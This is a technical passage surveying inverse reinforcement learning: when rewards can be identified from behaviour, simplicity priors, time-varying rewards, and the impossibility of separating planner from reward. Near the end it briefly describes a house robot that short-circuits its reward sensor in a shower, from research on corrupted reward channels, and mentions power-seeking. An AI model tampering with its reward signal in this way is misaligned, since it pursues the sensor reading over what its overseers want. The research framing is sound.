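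The condition follows from the formula for compatible rewards. Each environment gives its own expression for r(s, a), with its own policy and its own unknown value function, v₁ or v₂. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal. Writing T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the transition probabilities of action a in the two environments gives, for every action,

(I − γ₁T¹ₐ)v₁ − (I − γ₂T²ₐ)v₂ = log π₂(a | ·) − log π₁(a | ·)

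where the dot means that there is one equation for each state. With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values in v₁ and v₂. One direction always remains free, because adding the same constant to every reward changes both value functions and neither policy. The reward is identifiable up to that constant if there is no other free direction.

In Cao and colleagues' version of this condition, v₁ or v₂ must be constant whenever v₁ − γ₁T¹ₐv₁ equals v₂ − γ₂T²ₐv₂ for every action. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains it in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one nontrivial potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another in the second.

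The original condition is hard to check, but Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent one that a computer can check easily. For two environments, it uses a matrix with one block of rows per action a, where each block is I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, meaning its number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1. With three environments, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3|S| − 1.

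Two agents in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Here the matrix consists of the differences between the transition probabilities of one action and those of each of the others, and its rank must be |S| − 1, the highest possible. At this rank, a constant is the only quantity whose expected next value never depends on the agent's choice. An agent with a discount factor of zero reveals how the immediate rewards compare in each state. A patient agent's departures from that pattern reveal how the futures compare, but only for futures that the agent can influence, which is why choices must matter. In practice, it would probably be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things, differ in patience, and have discount factors that the observer knows.

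A deadline can do some of the same work. Shehab and colleagues write out the formula for compatible rewards when the task ends after T steps:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − γ × (expected v_{t+1} of the next state)

with v_T = 0. If the reward can change at every step, each step brings |S| new unknowns and the ambiguity is larger than before. But if the reward stays the same, every step constrains the same numbers. At the last step no future remains, so the log-odds are simply differences in immediate reward. One step earlier they also include the value of the state in which the person will face the last choice. Someone approaching a deadline thus passes through a series of slightly different problems, and the observer can learn from how the behaviour changes. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering an unchanging reward in this way. Shehab and colleagues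 allow changes but look for the reward with the fewest, which is a form of simplicity prior.

### Things that more environments cannot reveal

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments will identify the reward if part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the person's actions or by the rest of the state. The weather is an example, as is the stock market for a small investor. The result holds even if this part behaves differently in each environment, because one can add any function of it alone to the reward without changing the person's behavior. Sunshine might be worth 5 or −5 to the person, but since nothing they do brings more of it, it adds the same amount to the total reward under every policy. The observer can learn that someone prefers walking to driving when it's sunny, but not whether they like sunshine.

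This matters to anyone trying to measure how well a person's life is going, because much of what people care about is outside their control.

A second difficulty is that observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities. Even small errors can change a matrix's rank, so a matrix that fails the test with the true probabilities can pass it with estimated ones. Rolland and colleagues warn of this problem and derive a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

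Restricting the reward makes it easier to identify. If the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of d given features, only d weights need to be found, rather than a number for every state and action. Two environments then identify the reward up to a constant if a matrix that also includes the features has rank 2|S| + d − 1. If the features can't represent a constant reward, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies it exactly. The delay experiment found the actual values of x and y because they were the only unknowns and every other reward was set to zero, so a constant could not be added. If choosing exercise had also carried an unknown penalty for effort, there would have been three unknowns and only two equations.

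### A reference action

Economists usually identify the reward differently, by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption, and Magnac and Thesmar gave the classic analysis of it in 2002. The action might be buying nothing or staying at home, and economists often set its reward to zero.

Let a₀ be the reference action. Putting it into the formula for compatible rewards and solving for v(s) gives

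v(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ × (expected v of the next state after a₀)

The observer knows r(s, a₀), the policy and the transition probabilities, so v is the only unknown. The equation has the same form as the value equation for an agent who takes a₀ forever and receives r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) at each step. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Knowing v, the observer can compute the reward of every other action. Intuitively, if someone rarely stays at home in a certain state, although staying at home is worth the same there as anywhere, the state must offer something better.

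In the television example, suppose the person can also do nothing, for a reward of zero. The person then watches television 70% of the time, exercises 26% and does nothing 4%. Relative to doing nothing, the log-odds are x = 2.8 for television and 0.9y = 1.8 for exercise, so the observer recovers both rewards without changing the environment.

But the answer depends on the reference being right. If doing nothing is really worth 0.5 to the person, perhaps because it's restful, the log-odds will be 2.3 and 1.3. An observer who assumes it is worth zero will infer x = 2.3 and y = 1.44. These values lie on the line x = 1 + 0.9y and fit the behaviour perfectly. Economists often call such an assumption a normalisation, as if it were a choice of units. The assumption is harmless for comparing policies in the same circumstances, since shaping does not affect their ranking, but it is a factual claim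 if the observer wants to know how much the person likes television.

According to van der Laan and colleagues, Geng and colleagues (2020) turned the reference-action idea into a method, Deep PQR, which first solves an equation for the reference action and then uses regression to find the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the assumption so that the observer needs to know only the average reward in each state under some known policy, called the reference policy. Always taking a₀ is one such policy, and choosing uniformly at random is another, which leads to the common convention that the rewards in each state sum to zero. They show that exactly one reward is compatible with any such average, and that the observer can compute it from the agent's policy and the transition probabilities. If a separate study had recorded rewards for people who followed the reference policy,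 the observer could use the average rewards from that study in place of a convention.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A third approach is to assume that the reward depends on where the person is and not on what they do there. If so, the observer can write the formula for two actions in the same state and subtract. The reward and v(s) cancel, leaving

log π(a₁ | s) − log π(a | s) = γ × (expected v after a₁ − expected v after a)

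The log-odds thus measure how the futures after the two actions compare. If these comparisons determine v up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities has rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition applies to two discount factors in a single environment. When it holds, a single demonstrator is enough to identify the reward, provided that a state-only reward exists.

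When every action has a predictable result, the condition holds if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the person can reach either in one step from the same state, because the choice between them then reveals how their values compare. Fu and colleagues relied on a condition of this kind in their 2018 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is often used to look for a state-only reward in the hope that it will carry over to new environments. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally which decision processes allow an observer to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues describe their own conditions as a generalisation of both results.

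The condition can fail when, for example, someone moving around a chessboard must step to a neighbouring square each time, never diagonally. Every option is then the opposite colour to the current square, so the person never chooses between black and white, and the observer cannot tell whether they like black squares. If the person can also stay put, the condition holds, because each square is then an option alongside its neighbours.

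State-only rewards suit a game or a journey better than ordinary life. If a person cares about effort, risk or honesty, how they reach a state matters as well as which state they reach. An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on states may have to attribute to states the rewards that belong to actions.

### Using the reward elsewhere

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard planners, a reward inferred in one set of circumstances may not determine the best policy in another. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly have different best policies in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor differs, except in environments where no action affects what happens next.

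They also measure how bad this can be, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 is the greatest possible distance. When the distance is large, acting on one reward could lose much of what the other offers. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy are at distance 0 from one another in the old environment, but in the new one the distances reach 1 for any policy and any change in circumstances, however small.

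Even a small change can do a lot of harm, because the invisible part of the reward can be any size. Suppose a commuter's bus is early half the time and late half the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward for an early bus and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for a late one leaves the expected reward of taking the bus unchanged, so the commuter's choices cannot rule out this adjustment. If a new timetable makes the bus early 51% of the time, the same adjustment adds 20 to the expected reward of taking it. In the units used here, that would be enough to make almost anyone take the bus, and an adjustment of a million instead of a thousand would add 20,000.

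Shaping fails in a similar way when the discount factor changes. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which does not change the optimal policy, plus an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′. If γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.89 and Φ(s′) = 1,000, the extra reward is 10.

Shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged after transition probabilities change if the reward is written in terms of the next state, because the shaping terms cancel along each path, however likely the path is. But methods like that of Cao and colleagues define the reward on states and actions only. The shaping term then contains the expected potential of the next state under the old probabilities, and the terms no longer cancel when those probabilities change.

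In the television example, suppose a new kind of exercise gives its reward immediately. The log-odds of watching television become x − y, which on the observer's line is 1 − 0.1y. The true rewards give log-odds of 0.8, so the person would watch television 69% of the time. The pair x = 1, y = 0 gives 73%, which is close. But x = 19, y = 20 fits the original behaviour just as well and gives 27%. Since y can be any number, the original behaviour is compatible with every prediction.

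These theorems are about the worst of the compatible rewards, and a sensible method would be unlikely to choose a reward with values in the thousands hidden in it. That would be due to the method's preference for small or simple rewards, because the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one compatible reward to another.

An observer who cares about only one new environment may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on two observed environments and an unobserved third under which an agent trained on any reward that fits the first two will also be optimal in the third. This condition can hold even if the reward is not identifiable. For example, an observer who has seen how someone travels in two cities may be able to predict their routes in a third without knowing whether they like sunshine, because the weather adds the same amount to the reward of every route.

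## Preferring simple reward functions

Even an observer who knows the planner and has unlimited data is usually left with many rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. To report just one of them, the observer needs some way to rank them, and the usual choice is to prefer the simplest:

minimise ℓ(R) over all rewards R that produce the observed policy

Here ℓ is a number that is lower for simpler rewards. Shehab and colleagues write the problem in this form and try two choices of ℓ. Researchers have used many others, and different reasonable choices can lead to quite different inferred rewards for the same person.

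In the television example, suppose the planner is correct, so that the rewards for television and exercise satisfy x − 0.9y = 1. One common penalty is the L1 norm, |x| + |y|, which is smallest on this line at x = 1 and y = 0. Another is the sum of squares, x² + y², which is smallest at about x = 0.55 and y = −0.50. The observer therefore concludes that exercise is worthless to the person under the first penalty, but that the person finds it unpleasant under the second.

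Both accounts predict that the person watches television on 73% of evenings. Their predictions differ once the television breaks and the person must choose between exercise and doing nothing, which is worth zero. The first account predicts exercise 50% of the time, and the second predicts it 39% of the time. If the true values are x = 2.8 and y = 2, as in the last section, the person exercises 86% of the time.

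A unit of x changes the log-odds by 1 and a unit of y changes them by only 0.9, so the explanation of the behaviour with the smallest L1 penalty puts everything on x. The squared penalty grows by more with each further unit, so spreading the explanation over both rewards gives a smaller total penalty.

### What can count as simple

The kinds of simplicity in common use are easy to confuse, because a reward can be simple in one way and complicated in another.

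| Kind of simplicity | What the observer minimises | What the person is like if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Small total size | ‖R‖₁, the sum of all rewards, ignoring signs | Has mild wants, and none about most states |
| Small squares | Σ R(s)² | Has many mild wants rather than a few strong ones |
| Few non-zero rewards | The number of states with R(s) ≠ 0 | Is indifferent to most states |
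| Few features | K, where R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s) | Cares about a few aspects of any situation |
| Few changes | The number of steps t at which R_{t+1} ≠ R_t | Rarely has a change of heart |
| Smoothness | RᵀC⁻¹R, where C holds the expected similarity of each pair of rewards | Feels much the same about similar situations |
| Limited network | The misfit to the data, over rewards f_θ(s) that a given neural network f can represent | Has wants that fit the network's design |
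| Short description | L(R), the length of the shortest program that computes R | Has wants that someone could state briefly |

The L1 penalty goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Among the rewards that pass their test for an optimal demonstrator, they looked for the one that maximises

Σ (smallest margin in state s) − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over states. A margin is how much better the next state is, on average, after the demonstrator's action than after some other action. No reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell chose the L1 norm because it encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and raising λ makes the inferred reward simpler. The norm also stands in for the number of non-zero rewards, which is generally much harder to minimise. Doubling every reward doubles both terms of the formula,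 so the best reward is either zero everywhere or as large as R_max allows. The observer therefore cannot infer from its size how strongly the demonstrator wants anything.

The next most familiar approach is to limit the features that the reward can depend on. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the next car. Economists often make a similar assumption, that the reward follows a known formula with few unknown parameters. Rawat and Rust list this as one of the standard ways to identify a reward, alongside the reference action.

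A network's architecture can favor some reward functions over others without an explicit penalty. In work mentioned in The Gradient, Wulfmeier and colleagues represented rewards with fully convolutional networks. Such a network applies the same calculation everywhere on a map, so places with the same surroundings get the same reward. It would therefore have trouble representing someone's preference for the street corner where they grew up over otherwise identical corners.

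The most general kind of simplicity is having a short description. A prior based on it gives a reward function R a probability proportional to 2^(−L(R)), where L(R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R, so each extra bit halves the probability. For example, rewarding all 32 black squares of a chessboard equally takes a shorter description than rewarding five randomly chosen squares by different amounts, even though it involves more non-zero rewards. No general procedure can compute L(R), and its value depends somewhat on the programming language.

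### How a prior chooses between rewards

Ramachandran and Amir treat the preference for simple rewards as a probability distribution over rewards, held before seeing any behaviour. They suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards:

Gaussian: P(R(s) = r) ∝ exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Laplace: P(R(s) = r) ∝ exp(−|r| / b)

The constants σ and b set how large a reward the observer expects. Taking the negative logarithm of the Gaussian prior gives the squared penalty, and doing the same with the Laplace prior gives the L1 penalty. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Qiao and Beling argue that in problems with finitely many states, an observer can find the most probable reward by solving a convex quadratic program,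 which computers can do efficiently.

Once the planner is fixed, Bayes' rule limits what such a prior can do. Let D be the record of behaviour. For any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

If two reward functions produce the same policy, their likelihood ratio is always 1, so the observer's relative confidence in them stays the same as in the prior, however much behavior is observed. If they produce different policies, enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior.

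The observer also has to decide how to summarise the result. In the television example, with a Laplace prior of b = 1 on both rewards, the most probable point on the line is (1, 0), but (0, −1.11) is 89% as probable, and the average over the whole line is about (0.53, −0.52). An observer who reports the peak would therefore conclude that exercise is worthless to the person, while one who reports the average would conclude that it is unpleasant. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average, because posterior distributions over rewards often have several peaks and the highest may not be representative. In the example, there is a 26% chance that the person likes exercise at all and a less than 1% chance that y is 2 or more.

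Their other priors use knowledge of the task. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest have low or negative rewards, they propose a Beta distribution with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones. For adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure, they use an Ising prior, from the physics of magnets, to link the rewards of states that differ in one detail. For example, once the player has the treasure, whether the door is locked hardly affects the reward. With this prior, they recovered the rewards of generated games significantly better than with priors that lacked this knowledge.

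### Equivalent rewards are not equally simple

Potential shaping can turn a simple reward into a complicated one without changing the behaviour. For example, suppose a person is in a corridor of ten rooms with an exit at one end. At each step, they walk one room towards the exit or one room away from it. If they walk away from the exit in the room farthest from it, they bump into the wall. The discount factor is 0.9.

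Suppose the person gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. If we shape this reward using the optimal value of each room as the potential, reaching the exit and every step towards it earn 0. A step in the wrong direction has a penalty of 0.19 in the room next to the exit, and the penalty shrinks by 10% with each room further back, except that bumping into the far wall has a penalty of 0.04. Under all the standard planners, someone who wants to get out, as the original reward describes, behaves identically to someone who feels nothing on getting out but dislikes walking the wrong way, as the shaped reward describes.

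The first reward has one non-zero entry and the second has ten. Their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.20, so the L1 penalty also favours the first, though only slightly. But their squares sum to 1 and 0.16, so the squared penalty favours the second by a wide margin.

Adding a constant to every reward can matter even more. In a never-ending task with 100 states, a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 in that state and −1 in the other 99. The absolute values of the rewards sum to 1 in the first case and 99 in the second, so an L1 penalty strongly favours describing the person as having one pleasure over describing them as miserable almost everywhere.

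The result also depends on the units. Suppose the observer records exercise by the quarter-hour and a session lasts three quarter-hours. If w is the reward for each quarter-hour, then y = 3w, and the constraint becomes x − 2.7w = 1. The smallest value of |x| + |w| is now at x = 0 and w = −0.37. The observer now concludes that the person dislikes exercise and doesn't care about television, instead of liking television and not caring about exercise. Statisticians usually rescale features to a common range before applying a penalty, but the observer still has to choose the range and cannot tell from behaviour which choice is right.

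### A guarantee for small rewards

Small rewards are better justified when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. A reward that makes the demonstrator optimal under the estimates may not do so under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an L1 penalty protects against this. Their method finds the reward with the smallest ‖R‖₁ for which every estimated margin is at least 1. The margin requirement also rules out the zero reward.

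They assume that some reward of total size 1 gives the demonstrator's action a true margin of at least μ over every alternative in every state. Each margin is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that come from the transition probabilities. If no weight is wrong by more than ε, no margin can be wrong by more than ε‖R‖₁, so a small reward limits the damage. Scaling up the reward that they assume to exist shows that the method's answer has a total size of at most 1/(μ − ε). All its true margins are therefore at least

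1 − ε / (μ − ε)

which is not negative as long as ε is at most μ/2.

The number of observations that guarantees this accuracy grows roughly as n² log(nk)/μ² for n states and k actions. If the demonstrator's action only ties with another, μ is zero and no finite number is enough. The constants are so large that with 10 equally accessible states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives more than 400 billion observations for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, and an observer may need far fewer in practice. Komanduru and Honorio report that their method did better than Ng and Russell's at finding rewards that still make the demonstrator optimal under the true probabilities.

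That was the first such guarantee they knew of, but it covers only the policy, so the inferred reward may still differ from the demonstrator's. A small reward is preferred because it is less sensitive to estimation errors, a reason that would hold even if people's wants were enormous.

### Similar situations, similar rewards

Smoothness is a different kind of assumption, because it lets the observer guess the reward of a state that the person has never visited. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior in which the rewards of any two states i and j have a covariance of

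c × exp(−½ Σ Λₖ (fₖ(i) − fₖ(j))²)

where fₖ(i) is the value of feature k in state i, Λₖ is the weight of that feature and c sets the overall scale. If two states agree on every heavily weighted feature, the exponential is close to 1 and their rewards must be nearly equal. The method learns the weights from the demonstrations, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It thus combines smoothness with a preference for few features, but the reward need not be a weighted sum of them.

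One test of the Gaussian-process method used a simulated three-lane highway. People drove as fast as they could, but were not to exceed double the speed of the traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. This rule takes few words to state, but no weighted sum of speed and distance can express it, because speed is bad only when the police are close. The Gaussian-process method learned rewards that captured the rule better than those learned by a maximum entropy method with linear rewards. In tests with computer-generated driving, its advantage was largest on new stretches of road.

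Levine and colleagues also tried the linear method with a Laplace prior. This improved the results in a grid world with coloured objects, but the method still could not represent the true reward. The Gaussian-process method needed only 16 short demonstrations to find rewards that worked as well as the true one. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and would expect little difference between the methods if the right features were already available.

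People's preferences don't always vary smoothly. A vegetarian may rate a stew with a little bacon in it much closer to a plate of bacon than to the same stew without any. Levine and colleagues offer a modified covariance for rewards that jump in this way, but the observer has to decide beforehand to allow for jumps.

### Wants that seldom change

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change during a task. In their grid example, an agent might explore at first, then become thirsty and head for water, and finally want to go home. Among the rewards compatible with the agent's observed behavior, they look for the one that changes the fewest times.

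This problem has a fast solution, although problems of this kind are usually very hard to solve exactly. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It tests whether one unchanging reward could have produced the policy throughout a stretch of steps, which only requires solving linear equations. It extends the stretch as far back as it can, places a change there and begins a new stretch. It finds each change by repeatedly halving the range of possible steps, which takes about log T tests for a task of T steps.

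This greedy method works even though the person's choices within a stretch depend on what they expect after it. The reward chosen for a later stretch can't make an earlier one impossible to explain, because the observer can offset any difference in later value by shaping every step of the earlier stretch with the same potential, which keeps its reward constant. (The paper's proof adjusts only the last reward in the stretch, which would itself be a change, but adjusting every step alike fixes this.) Whether a single reward can explain a stretch therefore depends only on which steps the stretch covers. If a single reward can explain a stretch, a single reward can also explain any part of it, so no other schedule has fewer changes.

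The result requires a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, a known discount factor, known transition probabilities and the exact policy at every step. To see how much the last condition matters, Shehab and colleagues ran the algorithm on a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 steps. The true reward changed five times, at random moments. They repeated this for ten random rewards and scored how well the algorithm divided up the task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

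| Recorded runs of the task | Changes found, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

When the algorithm is given recorded runs instead of the exact policy, it accepts any reward that fits the observed frequencies within an error bar. If a million runs spread evenly over the grid, they visit each cell 40,000 times at each step. At the confidence level used, the error bar on the log-probability of an action that the agent takes a fifth of the time is still about 0.06. The reward changed by random amounts, with upper limits that rose from 0.1 to 0.4, so many changes were too small to distinguish from this error. The algorithm never overestimated the number of changes, which means that an observer with little data will underestimate how often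 a person's rewards change.

Unlike a penalty on size, a preference for unchanging rewards can be supported by the person's policy. Every set of compatible rewards contains a smallest one, so finding it is no evidence that the person's wants are small. But a policy in this grid consists of 5,000 independent numbers and an unchanging reward has only 125, so most policies do not fit any unchanging reward. If the person's policy does fit one, that is some evidence that their reward is unchanging, provided that the planner is right.

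### Wants built from few features

In their second problem, Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is a mixture of a few features, in proportions that change over time. The observer doesn't know what the features are or how many there are. Finding the features and proportions together is hard because the reward depends on their product.

They avoid this by writing the reward for each step as a column of numbers and placing the columns side by side in a matrix. If every column is a mixture of the same two features, the matrix has rank 2, and in general its rank is the smallest number of features needed. They then look for the compatible reward whose matrix has the lowest rank. This is still hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is a substitute for rank, much as the L1 norm is for the number of non-zero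 rewards. Unlike the algorithm for few changes, this method is not guaranteed in general to find the lowest rank.

A low-rank reward can still have complicated features. A reward that never changes has a rank of at most 1, even if it consists of 125 unrelated numbers. The features are also not unique, because "home" and "water" give the same mixtures as "home plus water" and "home minus water". Shehab and colleagues had to align their results using the true features before they could compare them.

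In the test, one feature rewarded being at home and the other rewarded being at the water, and the weight on each drifted randomly over time. The method recovered both features closely. The researchers then computed what an agent with the inferred reward would do in new grids and scored how well this predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward (higher is better). With walls added to the grid, the inferred reward scored −1.252, the true reward −1.250, and keeping the old policy −1.285. In a grid with cells that were hard to leave, the inferred reward scored −1.244, the true reward −1.222, and the old policy −1.302.

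Two rival methods did worse. One, by Ashwood and colleagues, also allows drifting weights, and scored −1.355 with walls and −1.278 with sticky cells. The other assumes the reward never changes, and scored −1.324 and −1.328. Three of these four scores were below the old policy's, so in those cases an observer would have done better to copy the behaviour than to infer a reward with the wrong structure. These results support the few-features prior when the true reward depends on few features. The researchers built the true reward from two features, so the experiment does not test whether people's wants have that structure.

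### Are people's wants simple?

Ramachandran and Amir justify their priors by arguing that many real decision problems have parsimonious rewards, with most states worth almost nothing. This is plausible for tasks that someone has set. One of Ng and Russell's own test problems rewarded a single state, and in chess only the result counts. A designer has to write the reward down, so an observer watching a machine trained on it has good reason to expect a short one. It needn't be sparse, though, because designers often add shaping rewards, like the small penalties in the corridor, to help a machine learn.

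This reason does not carry over to people, because nobody wrote down their wants. Evidence from route choice is mixed on whether people's reward functions are simple. Ziebart and colleagues described Pittsburgh's roads with about 20 features and predicted most of the taxi drivers' routes. The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe, however, has about three parameters for every recorded trip. This might show that people care about a great many details of a journey, but some of the parameters could stand in for facts about the roads that the map leaves out.

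It also isn't clear which features a person's reward would have to be sparse in. Someone who cares only about their health has a very simple reward if health is one of the features. But if the observer has recorded only meals, walks and bedtimes, the best available reward for the same person will be non-zero almost everywhere. Similarly, the reward of a person who wants water when thirsty changes over time unless thirst is part of the state.

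These priors are most worrying when a person cares about something that their choices never reveal. Suppose none of the recorded choices affected the health of the person's sister. An L1 or squared penalty will set the reward for her health to exactly zero, the same value the observer would infer for someone who did not care about her health. An assistant that acted on this reward would sacrifice the sister's health for any small gain in something the reward does include.

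Keeping the full probability distribution does not solve this. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the lowest expected loss, and under any prior that treats likes and dislikes symmetrically, the average reward for the sister's health is still zero. A better prior would include the fact that people usually want their sisters to be well, just as the prior for adventure games did better because it included facts about dungeons. But the observer would have to learn such facts about people from something other than this person's choices.

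## Why behaviour cannot separate the planner from the reward

In the last two sections the observer knew the right planner. In practice nobody knows exactly how another person turns wants into actions, so the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, and that the observer still can't distinguish even a person's wants from their exact opposite.

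Economists have long known a milder form of the problem, in which only the planner's discount factor and beliefs are unknown, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann let the whole planner vary. Rawat and Rust explain that even in the milder form, a policy is not enough to recover the discount factor, the beliefs and the reward together without further restrictions.

### A person who exercises on Sundays

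Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and what the person would do in every state, including states the person never reaches. Rewards R(s, a) lie between −1 and 1. The policy π is deterministic, so the person always does the same thing in the same state. This restriction is mostly for convenience, since a state can include the person's whole history, and a list of pseudo-random numbers can replace chance. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

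In a deterministic version of the television example, the person watches television every evening from Monday to Saturday and exercises on Sunday. Television gives an immediate reward of 0.6. Exercise gives a reward of 1, which arrives one step later from Monday to Saturday but immediately on Sunday, when a friend comes along and makes it fun. The planner is present-biased and multiplies a reward one step away by 0.25. From Monday to Saturday, it therefore values exercise at 0.25 and chooses television, which it values at 0.6. On Sunday, it values exercise at 1 and chooses that instead.

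With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, exercise would be the better choice every evening. In this account, which we call the intended pair, the person makes a mistake six times a week and loses 0.3 each time.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

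Ruling out the implausible planner that ignores what the person wants would hardly matter, because many other planners also fit the behaviour. Suppose there are N possible reward functions and M possible policies. A planner assigns one of the M policies to each reward function, so there are M^N planners. For any particular reward function R, exactly M^(N−1) of them turn R into the observed policy π, so every reward function fits the behaviour in equally many ways. If the observer finds all planners equally plausible, the likelihood P(π | R) is 1/M for every R, and seeing the behaviour doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the reward.

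For example, suppose a person either prefers television or prefers exercise, and either always watches television or always exercises. There are four planners and two rewards, which make eight pairs. Seeing the person watch television every evening rules out four of them. Two of the remaining four include a preference for television, and two include a preference for exercise.

Behaviour restricts which planner can go with which reward, but not the reward itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a longer version of their paper, find this pattern in the work of Evans and colleagues, who allowed six planners and inferred rewards and biases together from simulated people choosing restaurants. One result was that the person either chose very noisily or failed to foresee their own temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann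 say that one should expect this either-or form. They add that the method worked well partly because none of the six planners was anti-rational.

They also see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The parallel is a little loose, because what a person wants is also a fact about the person, though their behaviour doesn't determine it.

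Armstrong's earlier *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes a similar point with a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. We know its whole algorithm, but we can still interpret its values in different ways. It might want to press the first button, with the switch overriding it like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from an annoying obligation. Or it might always be rational, with the switch changing its tastes. A commenter objected that one might as well ask for the values of a pen with a retractable tip. Armstrong replied that many human values are like the machine's, easily swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. The objection seems fair for the machine, but it doesn't solve the problem for people, who presumably do have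 values.

### Half the worst possible regret

Suppose a helper must now act on the person's behalf without knowing the reward. Some policies might at least limit the damage. But Armstrong and Mindermann point to a theorem that rules out much protection of this kind:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R))

Here Reg(π, R) is the regret of the helper's policy π if the true reward is R. The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward. So whatever policy the helper follows, its regret is at least half that maximum under some reward.

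To prove this, take any reward R and its negative. Whatever π gains under R it loses under −R, so its two values sum to zero. Adding the two regrets therefore gives

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V⋆_R + V⋆_{−R}

where V⋆_R is the best value any policy can achieve under R. The best value under −R is minus the worst value under R. The right-hand side is thus the gap between the best and worst policies under R, which is the largest regret that R allows. It doesn't depend on π. Two regrets with this sum can't both be less than half of it. Choosing the R with the largest gap completes the proof.

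Suppose the helper has to choose for a single evening from Monday to Saturday. The choice matters most if television gives 1 and exercise gives −1, or the reverse, and the gap between the options is then 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A helper who always chooses television could lose the full 1.9. A helper who tosses a coin loses 0.95 on average in either case, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

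The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether the shower is really good or the sensor is broken there, and the same doubt applies to baking cakes. The unknown fault separates the true reward from what the robot observes, just as an unknown planner separates a person's reward from their behaviour. A reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann's draft presented the theorem as new, and the published version credits Everitt and colleagues.

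The first theorem implies that the helper can't rule out the worst reward by watching the person first, because every reward is compatible with the person's policy.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem that doesn't require the set of possible rewards to include every reward, only to be rich enough. The proof uses the fact that no policy can be optimal for both a typical reward and its inverse. In the paper's simplest example, one of two states is valuable and the agent doesn't know which. Its best policy is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

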